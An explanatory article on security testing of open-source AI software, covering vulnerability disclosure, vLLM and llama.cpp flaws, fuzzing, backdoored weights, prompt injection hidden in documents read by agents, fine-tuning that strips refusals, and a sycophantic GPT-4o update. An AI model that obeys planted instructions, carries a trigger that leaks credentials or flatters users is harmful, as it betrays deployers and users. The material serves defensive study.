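# Security testing of open-source AI software

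## What open-source AI software is and how software flaws are normally handled

Open-source AI software consists of publicly released AI models and the programs that train them, load them, serve them to users and connect them to other systems. Anyone can download it, read it, change it and run it on their own machine. Attackers can therefore practice on their own copies in private for as long as they like, and nobody can recall copies that have been downloaded. Security testing is the search for faults that would let an attacker steal data, take over a computer, shut down a service or make a model behave in ways its operator did not intend.

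Programmers have tested ordinary open-source software for decades and have settled on a routine for reporting and fixing the flaws they find. Much of the argument about testing AI software is about how far the same routine applies.

### The layers of a self-hosted system

A company that runs a chat model on its own servers is what security specialists call a deployer, an organisation that runs software for its own purposes. It assembles the system from parts that different groups wrote, often with little contact between them.

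The deepest layer is the dataset. Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, is a well-known source of training text. The company will probably never look at the dataset, though the model's behaviour depends on it. Training on this data produces the weights, billions of numbers that determine how the model responds. The Allen Institute for AI, for example, publishes the weights of its OLMo models. Weights are distributed in files of various formats. The safetensors format holds only numbers and a short description of them, while some older formats can also contain instructions that run when a program opens the file.

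A loading framework such as PyTorch reads the file and rebuilds the model in memory. Turning a stored file back into working objects is called deserialization. An inference engine such as vLLM then passes users' requests through the model and returns the output. The engine often sits behind a gateway such as LiteLLM, which routes requests among several models and holds the passwords for each, or behind agent software, which lets a model use tools and act on other systems. The company downloads most of the models from a model hub, a site that hosts them, the largest of which is Hugging Face.

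A security problem in one layer of AI software can spread to others. Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Securing the AI Supply Chain*, describe an attack on Ultralytics, a maker of image-recognition models. Attackers exploited a flaw to publish tampered versions of the company's software package, which secretly mined cryptocurrency on the computers of anyone who installed them. Developers of other projects that relied on the package, including the image-generation program ComfyUI, noticed the mining in their own applications and reported it on GitHub, the site where most open-source projects keep their code.

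In the same study, Nguyen and colleagues collected over two million discussions from GitHub and Hugging Face, used a trained classifier to pick out 312,868 about security, and read a sample of 753 closely. They sorted the problems into four groups: the system and its software, external tools, models, and data. Conflicts between software components and unsafe deserialization were among the most frequent problems. The count of 312,868 is somewhat uncertain because the final test of the classifier used only 100 posts, 18 of them about security. The close reading is more reliable, and it found many ordinary software problems as well as problems specific to AI.

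### Open source and open weights

Companies often describe a model as "open source" when they have published only its weights. The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit organisation that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, asks for more. Its Open Source AI Definition requires that anyone be free to use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose, and that the developer release what a person would need in order to modify it. That means three things:

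- the parameters, which include the weights;
- the complete code used to train and run the system, including the code that filtered the data;
- information about the training data, detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

Under the definition, weights count as "Open Source weights" only if the developer also releases the data information and the code. A model whose weights anyone can download is an open-weight model, whether or not the developer releases the rest.

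Volunteers tested the definition on existing models. According to the Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions*, Pythia, OLMo, Amber, CrystalCoder and T5 passed. Llama 2, Grok, Phi-2 and Mixtral failed because they lacked required parts or had incompatible legal terms. BLOOM, StarCoder2 and Falcon would probably have passed with different licences. The organisation does not treat these results as certifications, and all the models are now old, but many of the well-known ones did not meet the definition.

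The definition does not require developers to release all their training data. Where they cannot legally share some of it, such as medical records, they can provide a detailed description instead. Critics want full access, partly for security reasons. The Open Source Initiative replies that requiring this would confine open-source AI to a niche of models trained only on open data. Testers who have the weights can run the model and probe it as often as they like. But to check whether an attacker inserted something into the training data, they need the data itself, and even a fully compliant release may only describe it.

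The surrounding programs, such as PyTorch and vLLM, are simpler to classify because they carry ordinary open-source licences, whether or not the models people run on them meet the definition.

### One flaw, from discovery to update

Suppose an inference engine called Quillserve has a security flaw (both are invented). A handful of maintainers decide which changes enter the project. Users can upload an adapter, a small file that adjusts a model for a particular task, and Quillserve deserializes each upload without checking it. An attacker can therefore run commands on the server by uploading a crafted file.

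A researcher discovers this while reading the code. *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell*, from CERT/CC, a US centre that has handled such cases for decades, recommends coordinated disclosure, in which she reports the flaw privately to those who can fix it and the public learns of it later, ideally along with the fix. If she posted it online immediately, attackers would know about it before anyone had a fix. She writes to the maintainers and includes the steps to reproduce the flaw. Many projects, including vLLM, publish instructions for such reports. If nobody answers, she can ask a coordinator such as CERT/CC to step in. The maintainers reproduce the flaw, decide how urgent it is and start working on a fix.

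While they work, everyone involved keeps the flaw secret for an agreed period, called an embargo. CERT/CC warns that a leak becomes more likely as the period lengthens and more parties join, and that if one person can find a flaw, so can another. If attackers use the flaw before a fix exists, it is called a zero-day, because defenders have had zero days to prepare. Signs of active attacks are usually a reason to disclose the flaw sooner.

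The flaw also needs a name that everyone will recognise. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) programme provides one, called a CVE identifier. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), an authorised organisation called a numbering authority decides whether a vulnerability exists and assigns the identifier. Each authority may do this only within its declared scope, which is often its own products.

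If a product's supplier is an authority that can assign CVE numbers, it gets the first chance to do so. Quillserve's maintainers are not, so they ask GitHub, which assigns numbers for projects it hosts. Each independently fixable fault should get its own number, and other programs that copied Quillserve's faulty code share that number. The CVE Program tells authorities to assign a number whether or not a fix is available. The record is reserved until it is published.

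A CVE identifies one flaw in one place, and an entry in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) identifies the type of mistake behind it. The non-profit MITRE runs this catalogue, and its *New to CWE* defines a weakness as a condition that could, under certain circumstances, contribute to a vulnerability. Quillserve's mistake is an instance of *CWE-502*, the deserialization of untrusted data, which MITRE lists as often prevalent in AI products. It belongs to MITRE's *General Software Weaknesses that Appear in Products that Use or Support AI/ML*, a group of mistakes that are also frequent in programs without AI.

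The flaw then gets a severity score from 0 to 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). In current versions, a score of 7.0 or more is high and 9.0 or more is critical. The scorer answers fixed questions about how an attacker reaches the flaw and how much damage follows. Anyone on the network can take full control of Quillserve without a password or help from a user. In version 3.1, that gives 3.9 points for ease of exploitation and 5.9 for impact, for a total of 9.8. If the attacker needed an ordinary user's login, the score would drop to 8.8.

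*Vulnerability Metrics*, from the US standards agency NIST, cautions that CVSS "is not a measure of risk". The base score describes the flaw itself, so a Quillserve server on an isolated laboratory network gets the same 9.8 as one open to the internet. The score does not change when attacks begin unless someone adds that information separately.

The maintainers now write the patch, which makes Quillserve reject any adapter that contains anything other than numbers, and the researcher confirms that her attack no longer works. Anyone can watch an open-source project's code change, and a skilled reader can work out the flaw from the patch. Maintainers therefore often prepare the patch in private and release it together with a public advisory, which tells users which versions are affected and what to do. The numbering authority must publish the CVE record within 72 hours of disclosing the number.

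The record then appears in the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which NIST runs. NIST's analysts used to try to add a severity score and a list of affected products to every entry, which many companies rely on to decide what to patch first. The analysts could not keep up with submissions, which rose 263% between 2020 and 2025, according to NIST (2026). Since 15 April 2026, NIST has prioritized only entries that meet certain criteria. It still lists the others but does not schedule them for analysis, and it no longer routinely adds its own score when the numbering authority has supplied one.

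The number of CVEs has grown since. O'Flaherty (2026), in *CISA's CVE program shake-up*, attributes the increase to AI-assisted research and cites a forecast of 96,000 CVEs for 2026. Abdullahi (2026), in *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*, reported that the count had already passed 100,000 by mid-November. A small project like Quillserve could easily have a CVE entry that nobody at NIST has examined.

None of this protects a server until its operator installs the new version. The operator first has to notice the advisory, work out whether they run Quillserve (it may be bundled inside another product), and test the update.

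### How testers look for flaws

The researcher found the Quillserve flaw by reading. Testers have other methods, and each suits some layers better than others.

Static analysis examines code without running it. A typical tool traces how outside data could reach a dangerous operation. MITRE rates static analysis highly for finding unsafe deserialization. It works on frameworks, engines, gateways and agent software, and related scanners can search model files for hidden instructions. It is of little use on the weights themselves, which contain no code to trace.

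Fuzzing feeds a program large numbers of malformed inputs to find the ones that crash it. It suits software that interprets files or messages from untrusted sources, such as file-format readers, loading frameworks and the parts of an inference engine that receive requests.

Dependency scanning lists the outside components in a program and compares their versions with databases of known vulnerabilities. It can cover every layer made of code, but it finds only vulnerabilities that have been reported and added to those databases.

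In penetration testing, people with permission attack a running system as an intruder would. They can test the engine, the gateway and the hub, and also how a deployer has configured them, which the published code does not show.

Red teaming, in AI, usually means trying to provoke harmful or unintended behaviour from a model, often with carefully written prompts. In older security usage, it means a simulated attack on a whole organisation. AI red teaming tests the weights and the agent software that turns a model's output into actions. The behaviour it provokes may show signs of bad training data, but testers have to examine the dataset to find the bad data itself.

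### What the cycle takes for granted

Quillserve was an easy case because everyone could agree that letting strangers run commands on a server was a flaw. The CVE Program's definition of a vulnerability depends on such agreement, since it refers to the violation of "an explicit or implicit security policy". It is much less clear whether a model violates any policy when a cunning prompt gets it to write malicious code. Under the program's rules, numbering authorities may not decide whether to assign a number based on the type of technology alone, and they should assign one if they cannot reach a clear decision, but the decision still depends largely on judgement.

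The cycle also assumes that someone can make the repair. Quillserve's maintainers fixed their flaw by changing a few lines of code. A model weakness, which is harmful or exploitable behaviour that lies in a model's weights, has no such lines to change, and Nguyen and colleagues found that fixes for problems with models and data were scarce and often indirect. So that people can fix a "buggy" AI system, the Open Source Initiative wants developers to release the training code, the data-processing code, the parameters and all the data they can legally share. People who have only the weights can train them further, but they cannot remove the cause of the problem and repeat the original training.

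Quillserve's users could update by replacing one version with another. A corrected model can be uploaded to the hub just as quickly, but that doesn't change the copies already on other people's machines, or the models that others have derived from the old one by further training, compression or merging. Their owners may not know which model theirs came from, and some may prefer the version without the fix.

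## The view that AI software should be secured like other software

Much of an AI system is ordinary software, such as file readers, web servers and login systems. On one view, most attacks will come through those parts and the software industry already knows how to defend them, so AI developers mainly need to adopt the industry's existing practices.

*With Open Source Artificial Intelligence, Don't Forget the Lessons of Open Source*, a 2024 essay by the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), is an early official statement of this view. CISA, which helps protect US government and industry networks, published it a month after answering another agency's request for comments on models with widely available weights.

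### Harms the deployer wants and harms it wants to avoid

CISA sorts the harms from open models by what the deployer intends. Some deployers run a model to do harm, such as by attacking other people's computers or making sexual images of people without their consent. Others want to prevent the harm, like a utility whose model has a vulnerability that an outsider could exploit.

Most of the debate had been about malicious deployers. CISA thought that harms the deployer does not want deserved equal attention and would be easier to reduce, because the deployer also wants to prevent them. A utility, for example, will install an update or restrict access to a server if someone tells it how. CISA concedes that many protections will fail against criminals, who will remove whatever safeguards the developer added.

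CISA therefore recommends defending against cyberattacks by strengthening the targets. Software without the most common classes of flaw resists attack whether a person or a model wrote the exploit. Stronger software does not help the victims of fake sexual images, so CISA suggests other measures for them, such as filtering the training data of widely distributed models. The case for relying on existing security practice is thus much stronger for unwanted harms than for intended ones.

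### Model hubs as package repositories

Programmers download software components from package repositories, such as PyPI for Python. Model hubs serve a similar purpose for models, and CISA wants their operators to work towards the same security standards. *Principles for Package Repository Security* (Cable and Steindler, 2024) sets out these standards in four levels, from 0 (very little security) to 3 (advanced). Every repository should aim for at least level 1, while level 3 is more of an aspiration, especially for small repositories. The levels are voluntary (CISA, 2024).

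The simplest way for an attacker to replace a popular model on a hub with a tampered copy is to steal the publisher's password. At level 1 the hub offers a second login step, at level 2 it requires one for the most important packages (such as the top 1% by downloads), and at level 3 it requires one for every maintainer. Even if the attacker gets in, a level 2 hub does not let anyone replace the file behind an existing version number. Users can also protect themselves by recording the file's hash, a short fingerprint computed from its contents, and having their download tool reject any file that doesn't match.

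The attacker might instead upload the tampered copy under a name that looks like the original. Under level 1, hubs should guard against lookalike names, and under level 2, they should scan for known malware and give users a way to report suspicious files.

These measures generally transfer well because a hub stores and delivers files regardless of what is in them, but two transfer less well. Malware scans cannot find harmful behaviour in a model's weights. Level 3 also calls for build provenance, a record of how a package was made from its source code. The equivalent for a model would be a record of its training, which many developers don't publish. CISA told hub operators to consider what might be different about AI, but left the details to them.

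### Tracing what a system contains

CISA also asked the developers of AI tools to make a system's parts traceable. In ordinary software, the usual record is a software bill of materials (SBOM), a list of a product's components and their versions. When somebody announces a flaw in one component, the deployer can search the list instead of examining every server.

CISA and agencies from the other G7 countries have since contributed to voluntary guidelines by the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) on what such a list should contain for AI. The guidelines start from the premise that "AI systems are also software systems", so the usual SBOM entries still apply. They also add entries for each model, including its producer, a hash of its weights, and its lineage (the earlier models it was made from).

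The lineage entry is useful because a country-of-origin label can hide a model's upstream dependencies and the behaviour it inherited from them, as shown by research from the networking company Cisco, reported in *Think You've Eliminated Chinese AI?* (Townsend, 2026). A company that bans a model may still be running a derivative of it under another name. An SBOM would reveal this only if whoever made the derivative recorded its origin honestly.

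In July 2026 CISA published a guide to open-source software for US federal agencies. In it, CISA describes open-source software as "no more or less risky than other software", but tells agencies to approach "open source" AI differently, because the licences do not guarantee enough transparency to judge whether a system is trustworthy (CyberScoop, *CISA issues recommendations to federal agencies on open-source software security*). When assessing risk, agencies should class an AI system as open source only if they can verify transparency into its key components, including its training data (Jamison, 2026, *CISA Releases Open Source Software Security Guidance for Agencies*). Otherwise, they should treat it as proprietary software of incomplete provenance and manage the risk more strictly (Help Net Security, 2026, *CISA lays out new guidance for using open-source software*).

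CISA is telling government agencies to treat many open-weight models like programs whose source code they cannot read. This is a more cautious position than the 2024 essay's, although the essay had already warned about undisclosed training data. It still fits the view that AI belongs within existing security practice, because agencies have long used such programs.

### How vLLM handles reports

The inference engine vLLM is an example of this practice in a busy AI project. The contributor russellb (2024) proposed a vulnerability management team, which the project approved that December. vLLM's *Vulnerability Management* lists four members. They assess incoming reports, work with the reporter and the maintainers on a fix, write the advisory, and try to minimize the time between the first public information about a vulnerability and the release that fixes it.

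Under vLLM's current *Security Policy*, developers fix critical and high-severity flaws, such as those that let a remote attacker run commands, in a private copy of the code. They fix moderate and low-severity flaws, such as those that only crash the service, in public from the start. The policy's reasons are that these lesser flaws do not let attackers run code or steal much data, and that more people will review and adopt a fix they can see. An earlier version had the same severity levels but did not divide fixes into private and public.

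Companies that distribute vLLM inside their own products need time to prepare security updates. In August 2025, *Security pre-notification policy for vLLM project* (Sidhpurwala, 2025) announced that the project would notify some of them before releasing security fixes. At first, only distributors of open-source operating systems could join. Under the current policy, organisations that use vLLM can also apply if they run it on a large scale, have an established security team or contribute regularly to the project. Members are typically notified a few days before the release, and the project can remove any organisation that publishes details early.

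Advance notice of a flaw helps large deployers update on the day of release, but it also makes a leak more likely because more people know about the flaw. A small company with one vLLM server may not qualify for advance notice, and would then learn of the flaw at the same time as any attacker who reads the advisory.

The flaws are mostly familiar. GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Vllm package* describes a recent case in which an attacker could crash a vLLM server by sending a compressed audio file of a few kilobytes that expanded to several gigabytes. The developers had already limited audio length, but only in the part of vLLM that transcribes speech. The chat feature used the same decoder without the limit.

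### CVE-2025-47277

A more serious flaw, disclosed in May 2025, shows how much a fix can depend on how people run the software. When a model is too large or receives too many requests for one machine, vLLM can spread the work over several. As a model generates text, it stores intermediate results for the words it has already processed to avoid recomputing them. A component called PyNcclPipe could send these stored results, known as the KV cache, from one machine to another.

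A server often has more than one network connection, such as a private one to the other machines running the model and another to the office network. vLLM had an option that was supposed to restrict KV cache traffic to the private connection, but PyNcclPipe listened on every connection regardless. Red Hat's *RHSB-2025-001 vLLM Distributed KV cache features* (2025) explained that an attacker on an untrusted network could therefore run commands on the server.

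According to MITRE's *CVE-2025-47277* (2025), the cause was a PyTorch component used by vLLM, which listens on all connections whatever address it is given. GitLab's copy of the advisory records that PyTorch's maintainers received a private report of this behavior and considered it intentional. So vLLM's developers had to work around it in their own code, and version 0.8.5 listens only on the private connection. Three parties had reported the flaw independently.

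OSV's *CVE-2025-47277* (2025), an entry in a public database of open-source vulnerabilities, gives a score of 9.8, the same as for the invented Quillserve flaw and for the same reasons. Red Hat, which sells supported versions of open-source software, rated the impact as moderate. Its bulletin does not give an explicit reason, but it lists four conditions that must all hold before a system is at risk:

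- the system runs vLLM's older V0 engine;
- it uses PyNcclPipe in a version from 0.6.5 to 0.8.4;
- the machine is connected to some network besides the isolated one for vLLM traffic;
- the operator relies on the faulty option to keep untrusted networks out.

None of these is the default in Red Hat's products. The 9.8 rating reflects what an attacker could do to a system that meets the conditions, while Red Hat's rating appears to reflect how few of its customers' systems would meet them.

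Red Hat recommended network isolation because the traffic between vLLM machines has no protection of its own. vLLM's designers put speed first, as PyTorch's did, and left it to administrators to provide a safe network. Updating vLLM to 0.8.5 makes the option work, but anyone who can reach the private network can still reach that traffic. The option would not have helped in Red Hat's products, which run vLLM in containers with a single network connection. Administrators of those products have to set rules about which other programs can connect.

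The case supports the view that ordinary security practice is enough, because nobody needed to understand the model's behaviour to find or fix the flaw. It also shows that this practice depends on administrators reading the security guide and knowing that they are responsible for securing the network.

### Fuzzing a program that reads model files

Flaws in file readers are another familiar problem, and programmers have a well-developed method for finding them. The popular inference engine llama.cpp loads models from files in the GGUF format. Databricks, a data and AI company, reported early on that the loading code did not check these files well enough, so an attacker could use a crafted file to run code on the computer that opened it.

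According to Crucible's *GGUF Format*, a GGUF file starts with a 24-byte header that contains a format marker, a version number, and the number of metadata entries and tensors (blocks of weights) in the file. The metadata follows, then each tensor's name, size and position, and finally the weights. An attacker can put any value in any of these fields.

Plain fuzzing would feed the loader random bytes. Almost all of them would fail at the first check, because random data matches a four-byte marker only about once in 4.3 billion tries. Coverage-guided fuzzing avoids this by keeping track of which inputs get further into the program. Crucible's *Fuzzing llama.cpp* is a guide to doing this with libFuzzer, a widely used tool from the LLVM compiler project. The process goes roughly as follows:

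1. The tester writes a fuzz target, a short function that takes any sequence of bytes and hands it to the loader as a model file.
2. The tester compiles the loader with two additions. One records which parts of the code run, and the other, AddressSanitizer, reports an error when the program reads or writes outside the memory it has reserved.
3. The tester supplies some small, valid GGUF files as samples. LLVM's *libFuzzer* calls this collection the corpus.
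4. The fuzzer takes a sample, changes it at random and runs the loader on the result.
5. If the changed file makes the loader run code that no earlier file reached, the fuzzer adds it to the corpus and makes further changes to it later.
6. If the loader crashes or AddressSanitizer reports an error, the fuzzer saves the file so that the tester can reproduce the problem.

Steps 4 and 5 repeat, often millions of times. The tool can start without samples, but according to LLVM, this is less efficient when the program expects complex, structured input. After a fix, developers can run the saved files again to check that the old problems have not come back.

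Security testers often find integer overflows. Suppose a loader multiplies the number of entries in a file by 4 bytes each to decide how much memory to reserve, and stores the result in a counter that can only hold values up to 65,535. A file that declares 16,385 entries needs 65,540 bytes, so the counter wraps round to zero after 65,535 and ends up at 4. The loader reserves 4 bytes and then writes far more, overwriting whatever lies next to them in memory. Real loaders use counters with much higher limits, but an attacker can exceed those limits by writing a large enough number into the file.

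llama.cpp had a flaw of this type, which OSV's *CVE-2025-53630* (2025) rates as high severity. The developers fixed it, but the fix missed some places. The vulnerability tracker Intruder lists a later flaw in the same file that let an attacker write at least 528 bytes past the end of the reserved memory. Had the developers fuzzed the corrected loader for long enough, they might have caught it, though fuzzing offers no guarantee, since a run without crashes may only mean that the fuzzer never tried the right file.

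The fuzzer cannot find some other flaws, however long it runs. This set-up detects crashes and memory errors, but CVE-2025-47277 caused neither, because vLLM worked normally while listening on the wrong networks. The fuzz target in Crucible's guide also tests only the loader, so it would miss a flaw in the code that receives users' requests. A GGUF file whose weights contain a backdoor, meaning hidden behaviour that a chosen trigger switches on, can still load without error, because the loader treats the weights only as numbers of the expected size.

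### Projects without vLLM's staff

One objection is that most projects lack vLLM's resources. Even llama.cpp has far fewer. According to its *SECURITY.md*, volunteers maintain the project "on a reasonable-effort basis". They ask reporters to allow at least 90 days for a fix and invite collaborators to help review private reports.

Supporters of the view reply that the procedure is easy to copy. vLLM's team has four members and uses GitHub's standard reporting system. The related project llm-d, which runs models across many machines, has adopted a similar process. Its *Security Policy* describes the people who investigate reports as community volunteers.

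The work still takes time, and supporters of this view say that companies that use the software should pay for some of it. In its 2024 essay, CISA argued that every software manufacturer should contribute to the open-source projects it uses, and applied the same principle to open models. *Open-source security rests on understanding risks, scaling fixes* (Geller, 2026) describes a report in which IBM urged developers to coordinate their security work so that they get more out of it.

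vLLM itself is some evidence for this reply. At least two of its four team members had Red Hat email addresses in August 2025, and Red Hat sells products that include vLLM. But Red Hat has a commercial reason to look after vLLM, and a small file converter or an agent plug-in may have no such company behind it. The objection therefore survives for much of the ecosystem. It is an objection about money and people, though, and new kinds of test would need both as well.

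### Weights that nobody can patch

A harder objection to answer is that developers cannot correct a model's weights by editing a few lines, or recall the copies already in circulation. One reply is that attackers seldom need to touch the weights. Mario Vuksan argues in the opinion piece *Your AI agent is only as safe as the packages it downloads* (2026) that nearly all of the year's incidents with AI agents came through the software supply chain. This is one commentator's reading of the incidents, but if it is right, better control of packages would have prevented more harm than better weights.

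Another reply is that security teams have always had to deal with things they cannot patch, by replacing them, limiting their access, or checking where they came from. For open-weight models, Microsoft and NVIDIA recommend starting by checking where the model came from, according to *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (Markovic, 2026). The deployer should use a cryptographic signature to confirm that the file is the one the developer published before testing how the model behaves. If there is no signature, the deployer should record that as an unresolved risk.

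A signature shows who published a file and that nobody has altered it since. It doesn't protect against a backdoor planted by the publisher. Researchers at the security company ProjectDiscovery built a backdoored model from an open base model, a public dataset and a rented graphics processor. Markovic reports that when they ran it through Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding tool, it disclosed a project's credentials when its trigger appeared. The researchers thought that almost nothing companies run today would detect this.

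The ordinary defense against this attack is to give every program only the access it needs. The model could not have disclosed credentials that the coding tool could not read. But people use coding agents so that a model can work on their files and systems, and the more access they give it, the more their security depends on what is in the model's weights.

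## The view that published weights need tests of their own

Restricting a model's access limits the damage it can do but doesn't change its weights. Supporters of a second view think weights need their own security tests. Ordinary practice depends on the developer keeping some control over a product after release, but nobody keeps control of published weights.

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) makes a detailed case for this view. Its 22 authors work at universities, the UK AI Security Institute, Hugging Face and elsewhere. They do not oppose open release, and they expect a good future to include both open and closed models, but they say research on keeping open-weight models safe is still limited.

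### What a developer gives up by publishing weights

A closed model is available only through its developer's online service, and much of its protection lies outside the weights. Separate programs screen requests and answers for misuse, and the developer can suspend a customer's account. A developer can publish similar filters alongside an open-weight model, but anyone who runs the model on their own machine can switch them off, and the developer cannot see how they use the model.

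A closed model is also easier to correct. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the earlier version. It could not have done the same with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading from Hugging Face over three million times a month when Casper and colleagues wrote.

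People also change the weights after release, which security researchers call tampering. Casper and colleagues report that people have given thousands of open-weight text models further training to disable their safeguards. Modified image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse.

Finally, several groups may work on the same model, often in different countries. One might train it, a second compress it and a third merge it with another model. Any of them could add a backdoor, and it may be hard to work out afterwards who did.

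Testers of ordinary software examine the version that people will run. A published model is often only the starting point for what people will run, so a test of the original may say little about the versions in use. Four of the 16 open problems that Casper and colleagues describe concern this kind of testing:

- Researchers have no standard set of tests. The existing tools cover only some kinds of tampering, and results depend heavily on the settings.
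- It is unclear which modifications a tester should try in order to estimate the worst case.
- Nobody knows which combinations of attack and defence are worth running and which are redundant, and running them all would cost too much.
- Model hubs host far more models than anyone can test in this way.

### Inputs built from the weights

An attacker who can only send prompts to a model has to guess which wording will make it misbehave, but one who has the weights can calculate how each change to the input would affect the chance of a particular output, keep the changes that help, and repeat. The finished input may be a string of characters that no person would have thought of. The attacker can do this in private, then use the result against any company that runs the same model, for example by hiding it in a document that the company's AI agent will read.

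Testers often use a fixed list of known attacks, which can miss this weakness because the dangerous input does not exist until an attacker makes it for a particular model.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of the government agency NIST that evaluates AI models, tested an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai against both known and new attacks. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) describes a simulated office in which the model worked with emails, calendars and documents, some of which contained hidden instructions from an attacker. None of the 31 publicly available attacks succeeded. CAISI then used an automated system to search for new attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 withstood more rounds of this search than other open-weight models, but fewer than closed American ones.

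CAISI ran the same search on closed models, which it could access only through online services, so the search did not require the weights. An attacker who also used the weights would have more information to work with.

### Backdoors

A backdoored model will pass any test that does not include its trigger. If the trigger is a sequence of three words from a vocabulary of 50,000, there are 125 trillion possibilities. A tester who tried a million per second would need about four years to try them all, even if she knew the trigger's length and what behaviour to watch for.

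Coverage-guided fuzzing is of little help here, because a model runs much the same code whatever the prompt contains. Testers who have the weights can look for other signs:

- **Differences from the parent model.** If the model derives from one that the tester trusts, she can compare the weights of the two, or their answers to the same prompts. But honest further training changes both as well, and the answers may differ suspiciously only when a prompt comes close to the trigger.
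- **Inputs that cause a suspected behaviour.** The tester picks a behaviour, such as disclosing a password, and uses the weights to search for short inputs that produce it. She has to guess the behaviour correctly. The search may also turn up strange inputs that work on a model nobody has interfered with, so finding one does not prove that there is a backdoor.
- **Unusual internal activity.** The tester plants backdoors in some models of her own, records the numbers they compute when the trigger is present, and trains a detector to recognise the pattern. The detector may fail on backdoors that differ from the ones she planted.

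Each method can raise suspicion, but none can show that a model is clean. The ProjectDiscovery researchers were similarly pessimistic about detecting their own backdoored model.

Another approach is to check how the developer made the model. Casper and colleagues discuss cryptographic methods that would, in principle, let a developer prove what went into training, or that it had excluded a certain type of harmful data, without revealing the data. For large models, these proofs currently take far too much computing power. The methods also mostly verify simple facts, such as whether particular data was present, so a buyer would still need to know which data to ask about.

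### Safeguards lost through further training

Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but further training can undo this, whether a criminal does it deliberately or a well-meaning company does it by accident. For example, a company that trains a model on its own customer-service records may weaken the refusals without noticing. A company that adapts a model therefore has reason to test it again afterwards.

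A test of the published version shows how often the model refuses. It may not show what the model could do if it stopped refusing, which is what matters when an attacker can modify it.

Researchers have tried to build safeguards that survive further training, and their papers often report that the safeguards withstand thousands of harmful training examples or more. Casper and colleagues found that when other researchers attacked these safeguards, the best lasted only several hundred training steps. Even a model that resisted thousands of steps might delay an attacker by only minutes and cost them tens of dollars.

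The effect of removing dangerous material before training seems to last longer, at least when developers filter out a whole field of science. Filtering works less well for general habits such as refusing harmful requests. It may also be hard to apply to hacking, because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge.

### Testing a model after modifying it

Supporters of this view therefore want developers to attack their own models before publishing them. The procedure has four steps:

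1. Decide what sort of attacker to plan for, including their budget, skills and data.
2. Modify copies of the model in ways that this attacker could afford.
3. Measure what the modified copies can do.
4. Compare the results with models that anyone can already download.

The last step is to estimate the marginal risk, meaning the danger that this release would add. If an equally capable model is already public, releasing another may add little danger.

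OpenAI followed this procedure before it released gpt-oss in August 2025. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (OpenAI, 2025) argues that a rigorous assessment of open weights should cover a reasonable range of the changes a malicious person could feasibly make. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the tests, which concentrated on the larger of the two models.

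The researchers imagined an attacker who could spend millions of dollars on computing, had machine learning experts and could collect specialised data, but could not train a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch. They played this role using OpenAI's own training methods, which were probably better than those most real attackers would have.

They first produced a version that almost never refused an unsafe request and was otherwise about as capable as before. They then trained versions to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking. For biology, they used specialist datasets and gave the model a web browser. For hacking, they used 264 capture-the-flag challenges, which are practice exercises where players break into a system to find a hidden piece of text.

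They compared the results with those of three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, and of OpenAI's closed model o3. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below the level of danger it calls "High". In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

The biology results show why the modification mattered. On one set of questions about creating biological threats, the published model scored zero because it refused to answer. After further training, it scored above the human expert baseline of about 20%. Testing only the published version would not have revealed this capability.

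The modified model was still worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. It beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and did worse on the others. In separate tests with SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, it scored about the same as o3 and three to five points higher than DeepSeek R1 with a browser.

Training made much less difference to hacking. The model improved slightly on professional-level challenges, but by less than the margin of error. None of the models succeeded in the simulated computer networks without hints. The published version had never refused these tasks, so training had no refusals to remove. Most of its failures came from general problems, such as managing time badly or giving up too soon on promising approaches.

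Wallace and colleagues also estimated that the model would need about 367 attempts per challenge to solve three quarters of the professional ones. They thought this many attempts might deter someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system, but could be practical for a well-funded attacker searching open-source code in private. The result is therefore less reassuring for the maintainers of a project like llama.cpp.

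OpenAI's internal safety advisers concluded that even the modified model did not reach the High level in either field, and the company published the weights.

### How much the gpt-oss tests establish

The tests had several weaknesses, most of which the researchers acknowledge. The training data was fairly small and included no examples of real zero-day attacks. The software around the model was simple, and other researchers have got better results by having several copies of a model divide up a task. A determined attacker might therefore have achieved more than the tests did.

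The comparison was also uneven, because the researchers gave the harmful training to gpt-oss but not to the rival open-weight models. This probably made gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to its rivals than it was, so the unevenness does not undermine the conclusion that the release added little. A more serious concern is that OpenAI designed the tests, ran most of them and then decided whether to release its own product. OpenAI had good reason not to publish the modified versions of gpt-oss, but outsiders who want to check the results must therefore repeat the work at their own expense.

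Wallace and colleagues themselves point out a further problem with relying on marginal risk. Each new model may be only slightly more capable than the last, but a series of such releases could still take open-weight models to a dangerous level. Developers therefore need to consider the total risk as well as the increase.

At first, few developers followed OpenAI's example. Casper and colleagues read the documentation for the most downloaded models released in 2025 by each of ten organisations, and found a report of tests under tampering only for gpt-oss. They caution that the other developers may have run tests without describing them.

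### Recent tests of published models

Most outside testing still examines the model as published. *Death by a Thousand Prompts* (Chang, Conley and colleagues, 2025), a study from Cisco, tested eight open-weight models with single-message attacks and with attacks spread over a longer conversation. Single-message attacks succeeded 13% of the time on average, and conversational attacks 64%. Conversational attacks succeeded most often against Mistral Large-2 (93%) and least often against Google's Gemma-3-1B-IT (26%).

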